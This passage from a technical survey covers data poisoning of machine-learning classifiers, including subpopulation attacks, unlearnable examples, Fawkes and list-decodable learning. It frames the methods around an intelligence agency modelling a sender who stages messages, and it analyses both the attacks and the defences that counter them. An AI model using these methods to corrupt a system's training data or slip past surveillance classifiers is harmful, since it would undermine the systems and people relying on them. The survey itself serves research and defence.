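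If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided that its models learn from as few examples as possible. The way to get a larger certificate is then to use models that need less data. Wang and colleagues trained on automatically varied copies of each image, which let them use more partitions without losing accuracy. The number of changes their certificate covered doubled on CIFAR-10 and tripled on traffic signs.

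Prior information about the classes can also reduce the amount of data a model needs. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) presents a method that uses language information to learn a class from a handful of examples. With three poisoned examples, its certified accuracy on one image collection was 96%, compared with about 60% for partition aggregation. The proof for the easiest setting excludes this kind of help, because it covers only learners that start with no information about which label belongs to which group. The proof would not apply to an agency that knew something about the hostile sender's real style before it collected any messages, but the agency would have to learn this from a source the sender had not staged.

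## Experiments in which one party controlled most or all of a group

A certificate that covers fewer poisoned examples than a class contains doesn't show whether the model would fail if someone poisoned the whole class. Researchers have tested this with photographs, film reviews and income records, but not with intercepted messages. In some experiments, they added two false examples to a small group for every honest one it had. In others, they altered every training picture of a bird or of a particular person's face.

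### Outnumbering the honest examples in a small group

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied an attacker who wants a model to fail on one subpopulation of inputs and work normally on everything else. If the model is trained to tell men from women in photographs, the subpopulation might be photographs of older men. The attacker can't see or change the honest training data, but has a separate dataset of the same kind and adds mislabeled examples from the subpopulation to the training set.

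Jagielski and colleagues found most of their subpopulations by sorting the data into 100 clusters according to a network's learned representation. They then planted 0.5, 1 or 2 times as many examples as the subpopulation already had. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on new, unaltered inputs from the subpopulation. Each figure is the average for the five worst-hit subpopulations.

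| Planted examples per honest one | Planted share of the subpopulation | CIFAR-10 photographs | Faces | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 29 | 24 | 4 |
| 1 | 50% | 62 | 39 | 13 |
| 2 | 67% | 63 | 43 | 30 |

These subpopulations were small, averaging about 180 of 25,000 photographs, 38 of 7,000 faces and 136 of 12,500 reviews. When planted and honest examples were equal in number, accuracy on everything else fell by only 1.3, 2.9 and 0.5 points, respectively.

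The damage does not jump when the planted share passes one half. A planted share of one third did a lot of harm to models trained on photographs and faces, while models trained on reviews held up fairly well until the planted examples were in the majority. Jagielski and colleagues also attacked groups defined by personal characteristics. In a set of income records, they planted two false records for each honest one about Black women who were high school graduates, and the model's accuracy on those women fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

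All the figures in the table describe the clusters that were easiest to attack, so they apply to an attacker who can choose among 100 clusters. The choice also depended on knowing what kind of network the defender used. When Jagielski and colleagues picked the clusters with a different network, the five worst-hit subpopulations of photographs lost only about 16 points, however many examples the team planted. A surveillance target can't choose a vulnerable group, because it needs the model to get its own messages wrong.

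### When a learner decides group by group

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learners can't be defended against this attack. They assume that there are two possible labels and that inputs fall into *k* separate groups with known boundaries. The learner assigns each group a single label, whichever is more common among the training examples in that group.

The attacker finds the smallest group, copies every example in it and reverses the labels on the copies. In a training set of *n* examples, the smallest of *k* groups has at most *n*/*k*, so this takes at most *n*/*k* planted examples. Both labels now appear equally often in the group, and nothing in the data shows which half is original. By the theorem, the learner then keeps its original answer less than half the time, though the attacker may need one more example to be sure, because the copies only produce a tie. When the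 groups differ in size, the attack can take far fewer planted examples. If 1,000 training examples are drawn from a distribution in which the smallest group makes up 1%, 20 planted examples are enough with a probability of over 99%.

This is the two-worlds argument again, applied to part of the data. The theorem adds that the argument works when honest examples in other groups have no influence. According to earlier work that Jagielski and colleagues cite, this condition holds for nearest-neighbour methods, mixture models and linear models with more parameters than they need. It may also hold for neural networks, but the evidence is only experimental.

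Real networks seem to meet the condition only in part. Even with two planted examples for each clean one, no subpopulation's accuracy fell to zero, which Jagielski and colleagues give as a reason to doubt that the theorem describes practice exactly. They also point out that the theorem covers only automatic defenses. A person with a varied and carefully labelled validation set could notice that the model was failing on one group, provided they knew which groups to check. An agency looking for a particular sender knows which group to check but lacks a set of that sender's messages that it can trust.

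In the running example, *n*/*k* is 1,000, or one sender's messages. But the hostile sender has no honest majority to outvote.

### Four defenses, with mixed results

Jagielski and colleagues then tested activation clustering and the spectral filter, both described in earlier sections, on one subpopulation of film reviews and one of faces. There were two planted reviews for each honest one, and equal numbers of planted and honest faces. The damage is again in percentage points.

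| Data | Defense | Poison found | Training data removed | Damage before | Damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| Film reviews | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Faces | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Faces | Spectral signatures | 45% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |

The spectral filter did slightly worse than chance, since deleting 15% of the reviews at random would have caught about 15% of the poison. On faces, activation clustering caught every poisoned image but barely helped. Jagielski and colleagues attribute this to the method discarding a quarter of the training set.

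The planted reviews made up two thirds of their subpopulation but no more than about 4% of the class whose label they carried, assuming the honest reviews were evenly split between favourable and unfavourable. Both defenses examine one class at a time, so they had the clean majority they assume in each class. Their failures therefore don't show what happens when an adversary writes most of a class. The defenses presumably failed because the planted reviews were ordinary reviews with the wrong label and did not form a distinctive group.

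The other two defenses were TRIM, which looks for high loss, and SEVER, which looks for an unusual influence on training. Jagielski and colleagues told both defenses exactly how many examples to look for, which a real defender wouldn't know. The results for four subpopulations of faces, with two planted pictures for each honest one, varied widely:

| Subpopulation | Damage with no defense | With TRIM | With SEVER |
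|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM repaired all the damage to one subpopulation but made the damage to another slightly worse. On film reviews, it did not reduce the damage when only the model's last layers were trainable, and reduced it by about 8 points when the whole model was trainable.

TRIM can work even when two thirds of a subpopulation is false, probably because the model also learns from similar faces outside the subpopulation. Nearly all of those faces are correctly labelled, so the planted pictures can still have the higher loss. Jagielski and colleagues built a small artificial dataset to show what happens without such outside examples. They planted 30 false points in one of its three groups of 20. The model fit the false points, so the 20 genuine points in that group had the higher loss and TRIM removed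 them.

### Larger models and very small groups

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models are easier to poison in this way. Larger models memorise more of their training data, so they might come closer to classifying each group separately. Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on income records, online comments and photographs of celebrities, reversing the labels of existing examples instead of adding new ones. They defined the groups by human annotations, such as the topic of a comment or the age and hair colour of a person.

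With two reversed labels for each correct one, the attack damaged the largest models more than the smallest on all three datasets, by 89% on income records, 45% on comments and 22% on photographs. Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. On one such group, 314 inoffensive comments on Buddhist themes, the smallest language model lost 2 points of accuracy and a larger one lost 82. For the biggest groups, model size made almost no difference because the attack damaged models of every size.

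Even heavy poisoning lowered accuracy on the smallest groups by an average of only 4 points for comments and 9 for photographs. In the earlier experiments, Jagielski and colleagues greatly reduced accuracy on groups of about 40 faces, but they had chosen clusters of faces that a network already treated as similar. Gupta and colleagues used categories that were meaningful to people, and the models apparently did not treat the smallest of these as groups.

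The largest models in the study were DistilBERT and ResNet-101, which are tiny by current standards, so it's uncertain whether the trend continues in larger models. The resilience of small groups is also less reassuring for an intelligence agency, because when someone reverses a few labels in a small group, the model can still learn from similar, correctly labeled examples elsewhere. The hostile sender's name appears only on its own messages, so the model would have no such examples to learn from.

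### Altering every picture in a class

Work on "unlearnable examples" is closer to the surveillance case, because all the labels are correct and one party can control a whole class. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) present a method for people who post pictures online but do not want companies to train models on them. The method adds a faint pattern to each picture, changing no pixel by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255. A model can then reduce its training error by recognising the pattern, without learning much about what the picture shows.

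They altered all the training images of birds in CIFAR-10 and left the other nine classes alone, so *s* was 100% and the global share was 10%. When every bird carried the same pattern, the trained network misclassified almost all new, unaltered birds as other things, such as aeroplanes, cats or deer. It did not start labelling other things as birds, and it classified them about as well as before.

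Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the bird test in *FUSE* with a newer kind of pattern. Accuracy on unaltered birds fell to nearly zero, while the other classes were largely unaffected. The same thing happened when they altered several classes at once.

The hostile sender's stock greeting works much like the pattern on the birds, and the sender may not need to design it carefully. Huang and colleagues found that a random pattern also prevented learning if every image in a class carried the same one, although a defender could get around this by stopping training early. Random patterns that differed from image to image had little effect.

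Huang and colleagues also ran a face recognition test that resembles the example of the 100 senders on a much larger scale. They altered every training photograph of 50 people out of 10,575, then trained a recogniser on the full set. The recogniser correctly named the 50 people in 16% of their unaltered photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. If its accuracy on the 50 would otherwise have been 86% too, the attack lowered average accuracy across all the people by a third of a percentage point.

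The same model could still judge fairly well whether two unaltered photographs showed the same person, even when that person was one of the 50, because it had learned from the other 10,525 people how to tell faces apart. This ability fell almost to guessing only when Huang and colleagues altered the entire training set. An agency might likewise learn from its 99 honest senders how to compare two writing styles. But to use that skill on the hostile sender, it would need at least one plain message that it already knew came from them.

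This damage may not show up in an agency's own tests. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked a network's accuracy while they developed another kind of pattern. Accuracy on altered training images kept rising as accuracy on the original versions fell towards chance.

### How much a few unaltered images help

The protection nearly disappears if some of the images in each class stay unaltered. Huang and colleagues altered a random part of the whole CIFAR-10 training set, then trained one network on all the images and another on only the unaltered ones. Cai and colleagues later reported the accuracy with 90% of the images altered. The table gives accuracy on new, unaltered images.

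| Altered share of the training set | Trained on everything | Trained on the unaltered images alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| 40% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| 60% | 91.1% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 87.2% | 84.3% |
| 90% | 85.2% | 82.6% |
| 100% | 16.4% | none left |

Accuracy declines slowly, with no sharp change at 50%, until 90% of the images are altered, which leaves about 500 unaltered images in each class. It collapses somewhere between 90% and 100%. The network learns very little from the altered images, but they don't stop it from learning from the others.

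The outlier filters and spectral signatures behaved quite differently because they had to identify which of two groups in a class was honest. A classifier doesn't have to do this when both groups carry the same correct label. It can learn that the pattern indicates a bird and that a beak and feathers do too. False labels, however, contradict the honest ones, so the classifier has to choose between them.

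If the hostile sender staged 900 of its 1,000 messages and wrote the other 100 plainly, a model trained on all 1,000 might learn to recognise both styles. A filter that deleted the 100 plain messages as outliers would raise the share of staged messages in the class from 90% to 100%, and could do more damage than the sender had. This is a reason to leave small groups of suspicious examples in the training set, at least when the labels are reliable.

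However, the argument rests on an extrapolation. The unaltered images in these experiments were spread over all ten classes, and neither group of researchers reported a test in which one class was 90% altered and the others were clean. A hundred plain messages may also be too few to learn from. The sender can aim for exactly 100%, whereas a person who alters photographs can't stop others from posting unaltered ones.

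### Pretrained models and the reply to them

Most of these tests used networks trained from scratch. Engineers now usually start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large general dataset, and adjust it to the task. Li and colleagues found that this undoes much of the protection. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and retrained it on a version of CIFAR-10 in which every image carried a pattern made with Huang and colleagues' method. The network reached 61.8% accuracy, compared with 84.1% after the same training on unaltered images. A network of the same design trained from scratch on the altered images reached only 16.4%.

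Accuracy after training varied with the method and the network. Li and colleagues tested six existing ways of altering images on this network and found accuracies from 23% to 83%. On a different network, accuracy was 81% with Huang and colleagues' method, compared with 88% on unaltered images. When Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers one by one with untrained ones, accuracy gradually fell, which suggests that pretraining had helped preserve it. A pretrained network already responds to shapes and textures, so it can link those to the labels before it learns to rely on the added pattern.

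Li and colleagues then designed a pattern to counter this. It pushes a pretrained network towards a particular label whatever the picture shows, which reduces the influence of what the network learned in pretraining. Accuracy on the first network fell to 14.4%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The pattern also worked on networks with other designs and on those pretrained on other datasets, though the effect was weaker in some cases.

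When Li and colleagues applied very heavy JPEG compression to images altered with the new pattern, accuracy returned to 68%, compared with 74% for unaltered images compressed the same way. Leaving 10% of the images unaltered raised accuracy to 72%, which restored most of the accuracy lost to a method built to defeat pretraining.

Cai and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that study, found that altered training images had less effect on CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures paired with captions. Before training on any CIFAR-10 images, CLIP classified 79% of the test images correctly. Training only its last layers on CIFAR-10 raised its accuracy in every case, to 90.5% with unaltered training images, 90.2% with images altered by the method of Huang and colleagues and 86.2% with images altered by Cai and colleagues' own method. It's hard to say whether CLIP was less affected because of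 its broader pretraining or because most of its layers stayed fixed, since Li and colleagues retrained the whole network and used a different pattern.

All these tests of pretrained models altered images in every class. The two bird tests used a single class, but Huang and colleagues trained their network from scratch, and Cai and colleagues reported no single-class result for CLIP. None of these studies shows how well a pretrained model recovers one fully altered class among clean ones, which is the case an agency would most like to know about.

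Pretraining would probably help an agency less than it helped here. The altered bird still looks like a bird to people, and a pretrained network can still recognize it, because the changes were limited to 8 brightness levels. The hostile sender has no such limit. If it has replaced its whole manner of writing, the messages no longer contain its ordinary style. A pretrained language model may have learned a lot about Arabic, or about how people write in a hurry, without having learned how this sender writes when not pretending.

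In another respect, the agency is better placed than these tests suggest, because processing often destroys fine patterns. Cai and colleagues showed that blurring the altered images raised accuracy from about 10% to 52% for one older method and from 14% to 54% for another. Blurring raised accuracy only from 16% to 24% for Huang and colleagues' method, and hardly at all for Cai and colleagues' own. Transcribing a phone call and counting the words removes far more detail than blurring an image. A target who relied on inaudible changes to the sound would probably achieve nothing, but a stock greeting would survive transcription intact.

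### Fawkes and photographs that are already public

Fawkes (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) is a program that lets people alter their own photographs before posting them, in case somebody collects the photographs to train a face recogniser. It makes small changes that move each photograph, in a recogniser's learned representation, towards photographs of somebody else. A recogniser trained on the altered photographs associates the user's name with the wrong facial features. When a street camera later records the user's real face, the recogniser finds no close match under the user's name and returns someone else's name.

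Shan and colleagues report that this prevented recognition at least 95% of the time, whether the party building the recogniser trained it from scratch or started from a pretrained model. They also submitted altered photographs of themselves as training data to commercial recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++. None of the three services then identified them in any of the unaltered photographs they tested.

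Fawkes is designed to mislead the tracker rather than spoil its data. If a user's class failed to train, the tracker might notice and look for a countermeasure. With Fawkes, the recogniser correctly identifies the altered photographs it already has, so the tracker sees a working model. The hostile sender has the same reason to stage consistent messages rather than fill them with nonsense.

The protection is weakest against photographs that the user does not control. Friends, employers, newspapers and government websites all publish pictures of people, and Shan and colleagues accept that a tracker who gathers many unaltered ones can defeat the protection. They report that users still avoided identification more than 80% of the time when half of the training photographs were unaltered, but only with the help of what they call a Sybil identity. This is a made-up person whose photographs are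 added to the training data so that the recogniser has another name it can attach to the user's real face. A sender who runs a second account that analysts take for somebody else's is using a similar method.

Intelligence collection differs from this setting in some ways that help the agency and others that help the hostile sender. Shan and colleagues assume a tracker who wants to recognise as many people as possible from public pictures. They exclude a tracker who is after one particular person, arguing that it would be easier to hire a private investigator to follow them. An intelligence agency is often after one particular person, and it has investigators. A Fawkes user has only one face and has to show it in public, while the hostile sender decides when to write plainly. Friends and newspapers may also publish pictures of a Fawkes user, but there may be nobody publishing the sender's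 private messages.

A tracker can also use Fawkes against its users. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Oriole*, assume that the tracker has a few unaltered photographs of the user and a copy of the program. The tracker alters the photographs in several ways and adds them to the training data under the user's name. Later, when a camera captures the user's real face, the tracker runs that picture through Fawkes too before giving it to the recogniser. The altered picture then resembles the altered training photographs, so the recogniser can identify the user. An agency might do something similar by rewriting a suspicious plain message in the hostile sender's staged style, but it would have to know the disguise in detail and have some of the sender's plain messages to learn it from.

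Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) raise a broader objection in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. They argue that people have to alter their photographs once, before publishing them, while a tracker can store the photographs and train a better recogniser on them later. If that recogniser works despite the alterations, the photographs no longer protect the people who published them, and they can't take them back.

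The history of unlearnable examples supports this, since pretrained networks can now learn a good deal from images altered by the 2021 method. In a test by Cai and colleagues, adversarial training, which teaches a network to ignore small changes to its inputs, brought accuracy on such images to 85%, about the same as with unaltered images. Researchers have since designed better patterns, but these don't protect the pictures people posted in 2021.

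An agency can also store intercepts for years and train each new model on the whole archive. A later model may well detect a few habits that the target added to otherwise normal writing, but perhaps not messages that the target made up entirely.

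## Lists of candidate answers and small verified datasets

So far the agency has wanted a single model of each sender. The two-worlds proof shows that no method can guarantee an accurate one when the sender staged most of a class. But if part of the class is honest, the agency can compute a short list of models, at least one of which is accurate. It may then be able to identify an accurate model using a few messages that it knows to be honest.

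Let α be the honest share of a class and *s* the share the adversary writes. If the adversary poisons everything it writes, α = 1 − *s*. If a hostile sender writes all 1,000 messages in a class but poisons only 900 of them, α is 0.1 even though *s* = 1.

### Why a short list is enough

Researchers call this list-decodable learning. The learner returns several answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate to within a stated error. The name comes from coding theory, where a decoder may return several possible messages when there is too much noise to settle on one. Charikar and colleagues, who suggested returning two answers for an evenly split class, showed that the approach also works when α is far below one half.

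Staged messages that resemble the plain ones can't shift the estimate of the plain style very far, and those that look very different form a separate cluster, which the learner can add to the list as another candidate instead of letting it distort the others. The sender can create several false clusters, but each must be about as large as the honest group to be plausible, so the size of the class limits how many there can be.

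With α = 0.1, a class of 1,000 messages could consist of ten separate clusters of 100. Any of the ten could be the honest one, so the list needs ten entries. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) uses this example to show that a list can't in general be shorter than about 1/α.

The list of candidates can also be kept short. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) sketch the argument in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* for honest data that follow a bell curve. Every plausible candidate has to account for at least 10% of the class. If the candidates are far enough apart, at least half of that 10% lies closer to its own candidate than to any other. Each candidate then has at least 5% of the class to itself, so there can be at most 20 candidates.

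### How accurate the best candidate is

Suppose the agency wants the average of the sender's plain messages, measured on many features at once, and let *σ*² be an upper limit on how much the plain messages vary in any direction. Charikar and colleagues proved that a list of about 1/α candidates contains one whose distance from the true average is at most of order

*σ*√(log(2/α)/α)

The main term in this bound is *σ*/√α. At α = 0.1 it is about 3.2*σ*, and the logarithm raises it to about 5.5*σ*, ignoring a constant factor unspecified in the proof. Once α reaches 0.51, a single candidate is enough.

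The square root arises because a cluster may capture only some of the honest messages. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier methods typically find a cluster that contains a fraction α of them, which here means ten of the 100. If the average of those ten lies a distance *δ* from the true average, they contribute at least α*δ*² to the variance of the honest messages. That variance can't exceed *σ*², so *δ* is at most *σ*/√α.

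This guarantee is weak for a single feature. If plain messages average 40 words with a standard deviation of 10, an error of 3.2*σ* is 32 words. But the 3.2*σ* limit applies to the combined error across all the features. With 80 unrelated features that each vary by *σ*, a typical plain message lies √80*σ*, or about 8.9*σ*, from the plain average, so the best candidate could be closer to that average than most of the sender's own messages are. The theorem also requires at least 1/α messages per feature, which comes to 800 here. A class of 1,000 is large enough, but at α = 0.05 the agency would need 1,600.

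Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that *σ*/√α is essentially the best possible error when the learner knows only a limit on the variance. If the honest data follow a bell curve with the same known spread in every direction, the best possible error falls to the order of *σ*√log(1/α), or about 1.5*σ* at α = 0.1. Their algorithm gets closer to this error by checking finer properties of the data's shape, but it needs far more messages and computing time. They give evidence that no algorithm can avoid most of that increase.

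The learner also needs α as an input. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) defines the problem for a known α. An analyst who assumes 0.1 when the true value is 0.02 gets a list that is too short and has no guarantee. Assuming a lower value is safer, but it lengthens the list and weakens the accuracy guarantee.

An average is a crude model of a person, but lists of richer models are harder to produce. In *List-decodable Covariance Estimation*, Ivkov and Kothari (2022) also estimate how the features vary together. The number of candidates on their list can be as large as 1/α raised to a power that itself grows with 1/α, and they guarantee only that the best candidate overlaps to some extent with the truth. For a linear classifier, the general bound from Charikar and colleagues is no better than the performance of a model that ignores its input. *Personalized Prediction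 By Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution* (2025) describes a version for classifiers, in which at least one classifier on the list agrees with the true rule on nearly all honest inputs. This version assumes that some rule of the permitted type labels every honest example correctly.

### Choosing from the list with verified messages

Charikar and colleagues also introduced semi-verified learning, in which the learner receives a large untrusted dataset, a fraction α of which is honest, and a small verified set known to come from the honest source. A solution to either semi-verified learning or list-decodable learning gives a solution to the other.

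An agency with a list of *L* candidates needs only about log *L* verified messages to choose one. Suppose each wrong candidate has an even chance of fitting each verified message. If nine of ten candidates are wrong, the expected number of wrong ones that still fit after ten verified messages is 9/1,024, or less than 0.01. For a list of 1,000 candidates, 17 verified messages also bring that number below 0.01. In the test Chen and colleagues describe, the learner takes each pair of candidates that are far apart, measures which of the two the verified messages lie nearer to on average, and then picks a candidate that wins all its comparisons.

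Conversely, the agency can use a method that needs *m* verified messages even if it has none, but it gets a list of candidate answers. It draws *m* intercepts at random, runs the method as if they were verified, adds the result to the list, and repeats. Each draw is entirely honest with probability α^*m*, so about (1/α)^*m* draws should include an honest one. With α = 0.1 and *m* = 3, 1,000 draws give a 63% chance of at least one entirely honest draw, and 3,000 give a 95% chance.

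Whether the untrusted messages are worth using depends on how many features the model has. With 80 features, the average of *m* verified messages is off by about *σ*√(80/*m*). That drops below 3.2*σ* once *m* exceeds eight, so an agency with that many verified messages could do better by ignoring the list. With 10,000 features, such as the counts of different words, it would need more than 1,000 verified messages to match the list, but the list would require 100,000 intercepts from this one sender.

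Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, treat a similar question for data of mixed reliability. Each example has its own known probability of being corrupt. If the analyst knows only that all honest examples lie within some fixed distance of a centre, the smallest squared error that anyone can guarantee is proportional to the lowest value of

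1/*N*(*t*) + *t*²

where *N*(*t*) is the number of examples with a corruption probability of at most *t*. The best method, up to a constant factor, picks a threshold *t* and throws away everything less reliable. Take 60 verified messages and 1,000 intercepts that each have a 90% chance of being staged. The verified messages alone give 1/60, or 0.017. Adding the intercepts gives 1/1,060 + 0.81, which is nearly 50 times worse. They would be worth adding only if the chance of staging were below about 12.5%. Charikar and colleagues can extract more from mostly staged data because they assume that honest messages cluster much more tightly than this.

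### Longer lists with higher accuracy

Until recently, no method could guarantee a small error when α was small, even for bell-shaped data. Chen and colleagues found that it is possible if the list may be longer. To guarantee a candidate within *ε* of the true average, measured in units of *σ*, the list needs a length of about

exp(log²(1/α)/*ε*²)

up to a constant factor in the exponent. They also proved that no method can manage with a substantially shorter list. The length doesn't depend on the number of features. Choosing from the list takes on the order of log²(1/α)/*ε*⁴ verified messages. The table sets the unspecified constants to 1 and compares this with simply averaging verified messages, for α = 0.1 and 80 features:

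| Permitted error | Candidates on the list | Verified messages needed to choose | Verified messages needed without a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| *σ* | 200 | 5 | 80 |
| 0.5*σ* | 1.6 billion | 85 | 320 |
| 0.25*σ* | about 10³⁷ | 1,400 | 1,300 |
| 0.1*σ* | about 10²³⁰ | 53,000 | 8,000 |

The list reduces the number of verified messages needed only when moderate accuracy is enough. Chen and colleagues' algorithm also needs at least exp(*L*) untrusted intercepted messages for a list of length *L*, which is about 10⁸⁷ even in the top row. Its requirements grow at a manageable rate with the number of features, but not as α or *ε* shrinks. The result covers only bell-shaped data with the same known spread in every direction, and leaves open whether lists can be equally accurate for less tidy data, such as intercepted messages.

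### Crowds with a dishonest majority

An agency may also depend on many informants or hired labellers, most of whom could be working for the adversary. In that case, a few verified answers can help much more, because the agency chooses the questions.

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider a long list of yes-or-no questions. Each worker answers *r* of them, chosen at random, and the learner is told the true answers to a few. If reliable workers make mistakes at a rate of *p*, the learner can recover nearly all the answers provided that

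α > 1/(2 − 2*p*)^*r*

If each worker answers ten questions and reliable workers make no mistakes, the threshold is one reliable worker in 1,024. If reliable workers get 10% of answers wrong, it rises to about one in 357.

Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. If the reliable workers make up more than 1/1,024 of the crowd and never err, more than 1/1,024 of the workers asked any ten questions will give the correct set. The learner can reject every set given by 1/1,024 of those workers or fewer, and there is always at least one such set. Doing this for every group of ten questions leaves only a few substantially different ways to answer the whole list. In Meister and Valiant's simplest example, the remaining possibilities are all yes or all no, and one verified answer shows which is correct.

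At the threshold, the dishonest workers can make all 1,024 sets equally common, leaving no information in the data. The method also needs more than *n*^*r* workers for *n* questions, or more than 10²⁰ workers for 100 questions with ten answers each.

*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) needs far fewer workers because it uses verified answers to identify the dishonest ones. Suppose 100 workers label every item as hostile or harmless, and 20 of them are always right. If more than 80 agree on an item, at least one reliable worker is among them, so the label is correct. Otherwise, at least 20 workers chose each label, so the agency verifies the item and dismisses everyone who got it wrong. Each verification removes at least 20 dishonest workers, so four are enough to remove them all. Zeng and Shen prove that the number of verified answers needed doesn't grow with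 the amount of data, even when the honest workers occasionally make mistakes.

This method assumes that workers can corrupt only the labels, since whoever runs a crowdsourcing project usually chooses the items. An agency could use it to check its informants, but it would not help with the hostile sender, whose deception is in the content.

### When none of the class is honest

If the hostile sender staged all 1,000 messages, α is zero. The required list length, 1/α, and the error, σ/√α, both grow without limit as α approaches zero, so the list is not guaranteed to contain an accurate answer. The software will still run if an analyst sets α to 0.1, but it may return ten distinct candidates that are all variations on the staged style.

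Verified messages also can't make the rest of the class usable. Charikar and colleagues say that untrusted data clearly can't reduce the need for verified data unless the learner assumes something about it, and they assume that a fraction α is honest. If none of the intercepts are honest, no group of *m* intercepts can serve as a verified set, however many groups the agency draws. In the formula from Chaudhuri and colleagues, the error would be 1/60 with the verified messages alone, and including examples that are certain to be corrupt adds 1 to it.

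The agency can still use verified messages to discover that the whole list is wrong. If it obtains several plain messages and none of the ten candidates fits them, the assumed value of α was probably too high. The two-worlds proof shows that the agency can't discover this from the intercepts alone.

### What a verified set proves alone

With no honest intercepts, the agency can learn about the sender's plain behaviour only from its verified messages. It can use these messages to train a model or to test one, and the value of a test is easy to calculate.

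Suppose the agency tests a model on *m* verified messages from the hostile sender and it recognises them all. If the model's true miss rate were *q*, the chance of this happening would be (1 − *q*)^*m*. Miss rates that make this chance less than 5% are implausible, so the upper limit is where (1 − *q*)^*m* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *m* log(1 − *q*) ≈ −3, and since log(1 − *q*) is close to −*q* for small *q*, the limit is about 3/*m*, with 95% confidence:

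| Verified messages, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate, 3/*m* |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it when a trial has found no cases of a suspected side effect. It also appears in the testing of biometric devices, which is closer to surveillance than drug trials are. Slides from the US standards agency, NIST (2015), list a guide to such testing among the main publications on the rule.

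One miss in 60 would raise the limit from 5% to about 7.7%. The limit is also higher for any subset of the messages. If only 20 of the 60 are transcribed phone calls, the miss rate for phone calls could be as high as 15%.

The rule doesn't depend on how the agency trained the model or how much of the training data the sender staged, but the verified messages have to come from the behaviour that matters. Sixty plain messages about family errands can bound only how often the model misses messages about family errands. If the sender writes differently when arranging an attack, the agency needs verified messages of that kind, collected in a way the sender didn't control.

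The verified messages must also be independent of one another. Sixty messages from the same conversation may share a mood, a subject and a handset, and could provide little more evidence than one. They must be new to the model too. An agency that uses ten of its 60 verified messages to choose from a list has 50 left for the test, which raises the limit to 6%. If it instead tests ten candidates on all 60 and keeps one that misses none, there are ten chances for a candidate to pass by luck. To keep 95% confidence, it must replace the 3 in the formula with log(10/0.05), or 5.3, which raises the limit to 8.8%.

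A model that attributes every message to the hostile sender would also pass this test, so the agency has to measure false alarms separately. That is easier because the other 99 senders supply plenty of honest messages. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "zero events" in a drug trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Here the agency knows who wrote each verified message, so it will notice every miss as long as its authorship information is right.

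The greater danger is that some of the verified messages are staged. If 20 of the 60 are, a perfect score only limits the miss rate on plain messages to 3/40, or 7.5%, but the agency will still believe the limit is 5%. Defenses that filter training data can be even more fragile. Han and colleagues report that existing methods assume between 100 and 10,000 verified examples, and that a single poisoned image among 100 made one of these methods worse than random.

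Checking the examples by eye is unreliable. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. A well-staged message would probably be even harder for an analyst to identify, since nobody has altered it. The analyst can confirm that a message is honest only from how the agency obtained it.

The choice of examples matters too. When Han and colleagues replaced a balanced set of clean images, two from each class, with randomly picked ones, the number of clean images their filter wrongly discarded rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. An agency with few verified messages should probably also spread them over different occasions and subjects.

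### Working with several models of one target

Suppose the agency has two models of the hostile sender that can't both be right. In one, the sender writes at night and opens with a stock greeting, while in the other, the sender writes plainly by day. Averaging the models would be a mistake, because if one has the sender writing 90% of messages at night and the other 10%, the average of 50% fits neither sender.

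It would also be wrong to treat the larger cluster as the more probable one, since the sender decided how many messages to stage.

The agency can keep both models and act only when they agree. If one of them is wrong on at most 5% of plain traffic, both can be wrong together on at most 5% of it. But if they agree on only a fifth of that traffic, those errors could make up a quarter of the answers the agency acts on. Ten models will all agree even less often.

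If missing the target would be worse than a false alarm, the agency can instead investigate whenever any model raises an alarm. It then misses the target no more often than the accurate model would alone, but it also gets every model's false alarms. At SKYNET's false alarm rate of 0.18%, one model would wrongly flag about 99,000 of 55 million phones. Ten such models that each flagged different phones would produce 990,000 false alarms, far too many to investigate.

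The agency can also use the disagreements to decide what to verify next. If both models predict that the sender writes in the same dialect, a verified message confirming it wouldn't help the agency choose between them, but a single reliable report of when the sender was awake and writing could eliminate one. With a longer list, the agency should look for facts that split the candidates most evenly, since verifying each one could eliminate about half of the list.

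All of this assumes that the list contains an accurate model. If the sender staged the whole class, two models can agree and both be wrong, and ruling one out may leave the analyst with another that is just as false. The analyst should therefore keep open the possibility that none of the candidates describes the sender, and give it more weight the easier it would have been for the sender to stage everything.

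## What the target cannot change: function, size of change, time and independent sources

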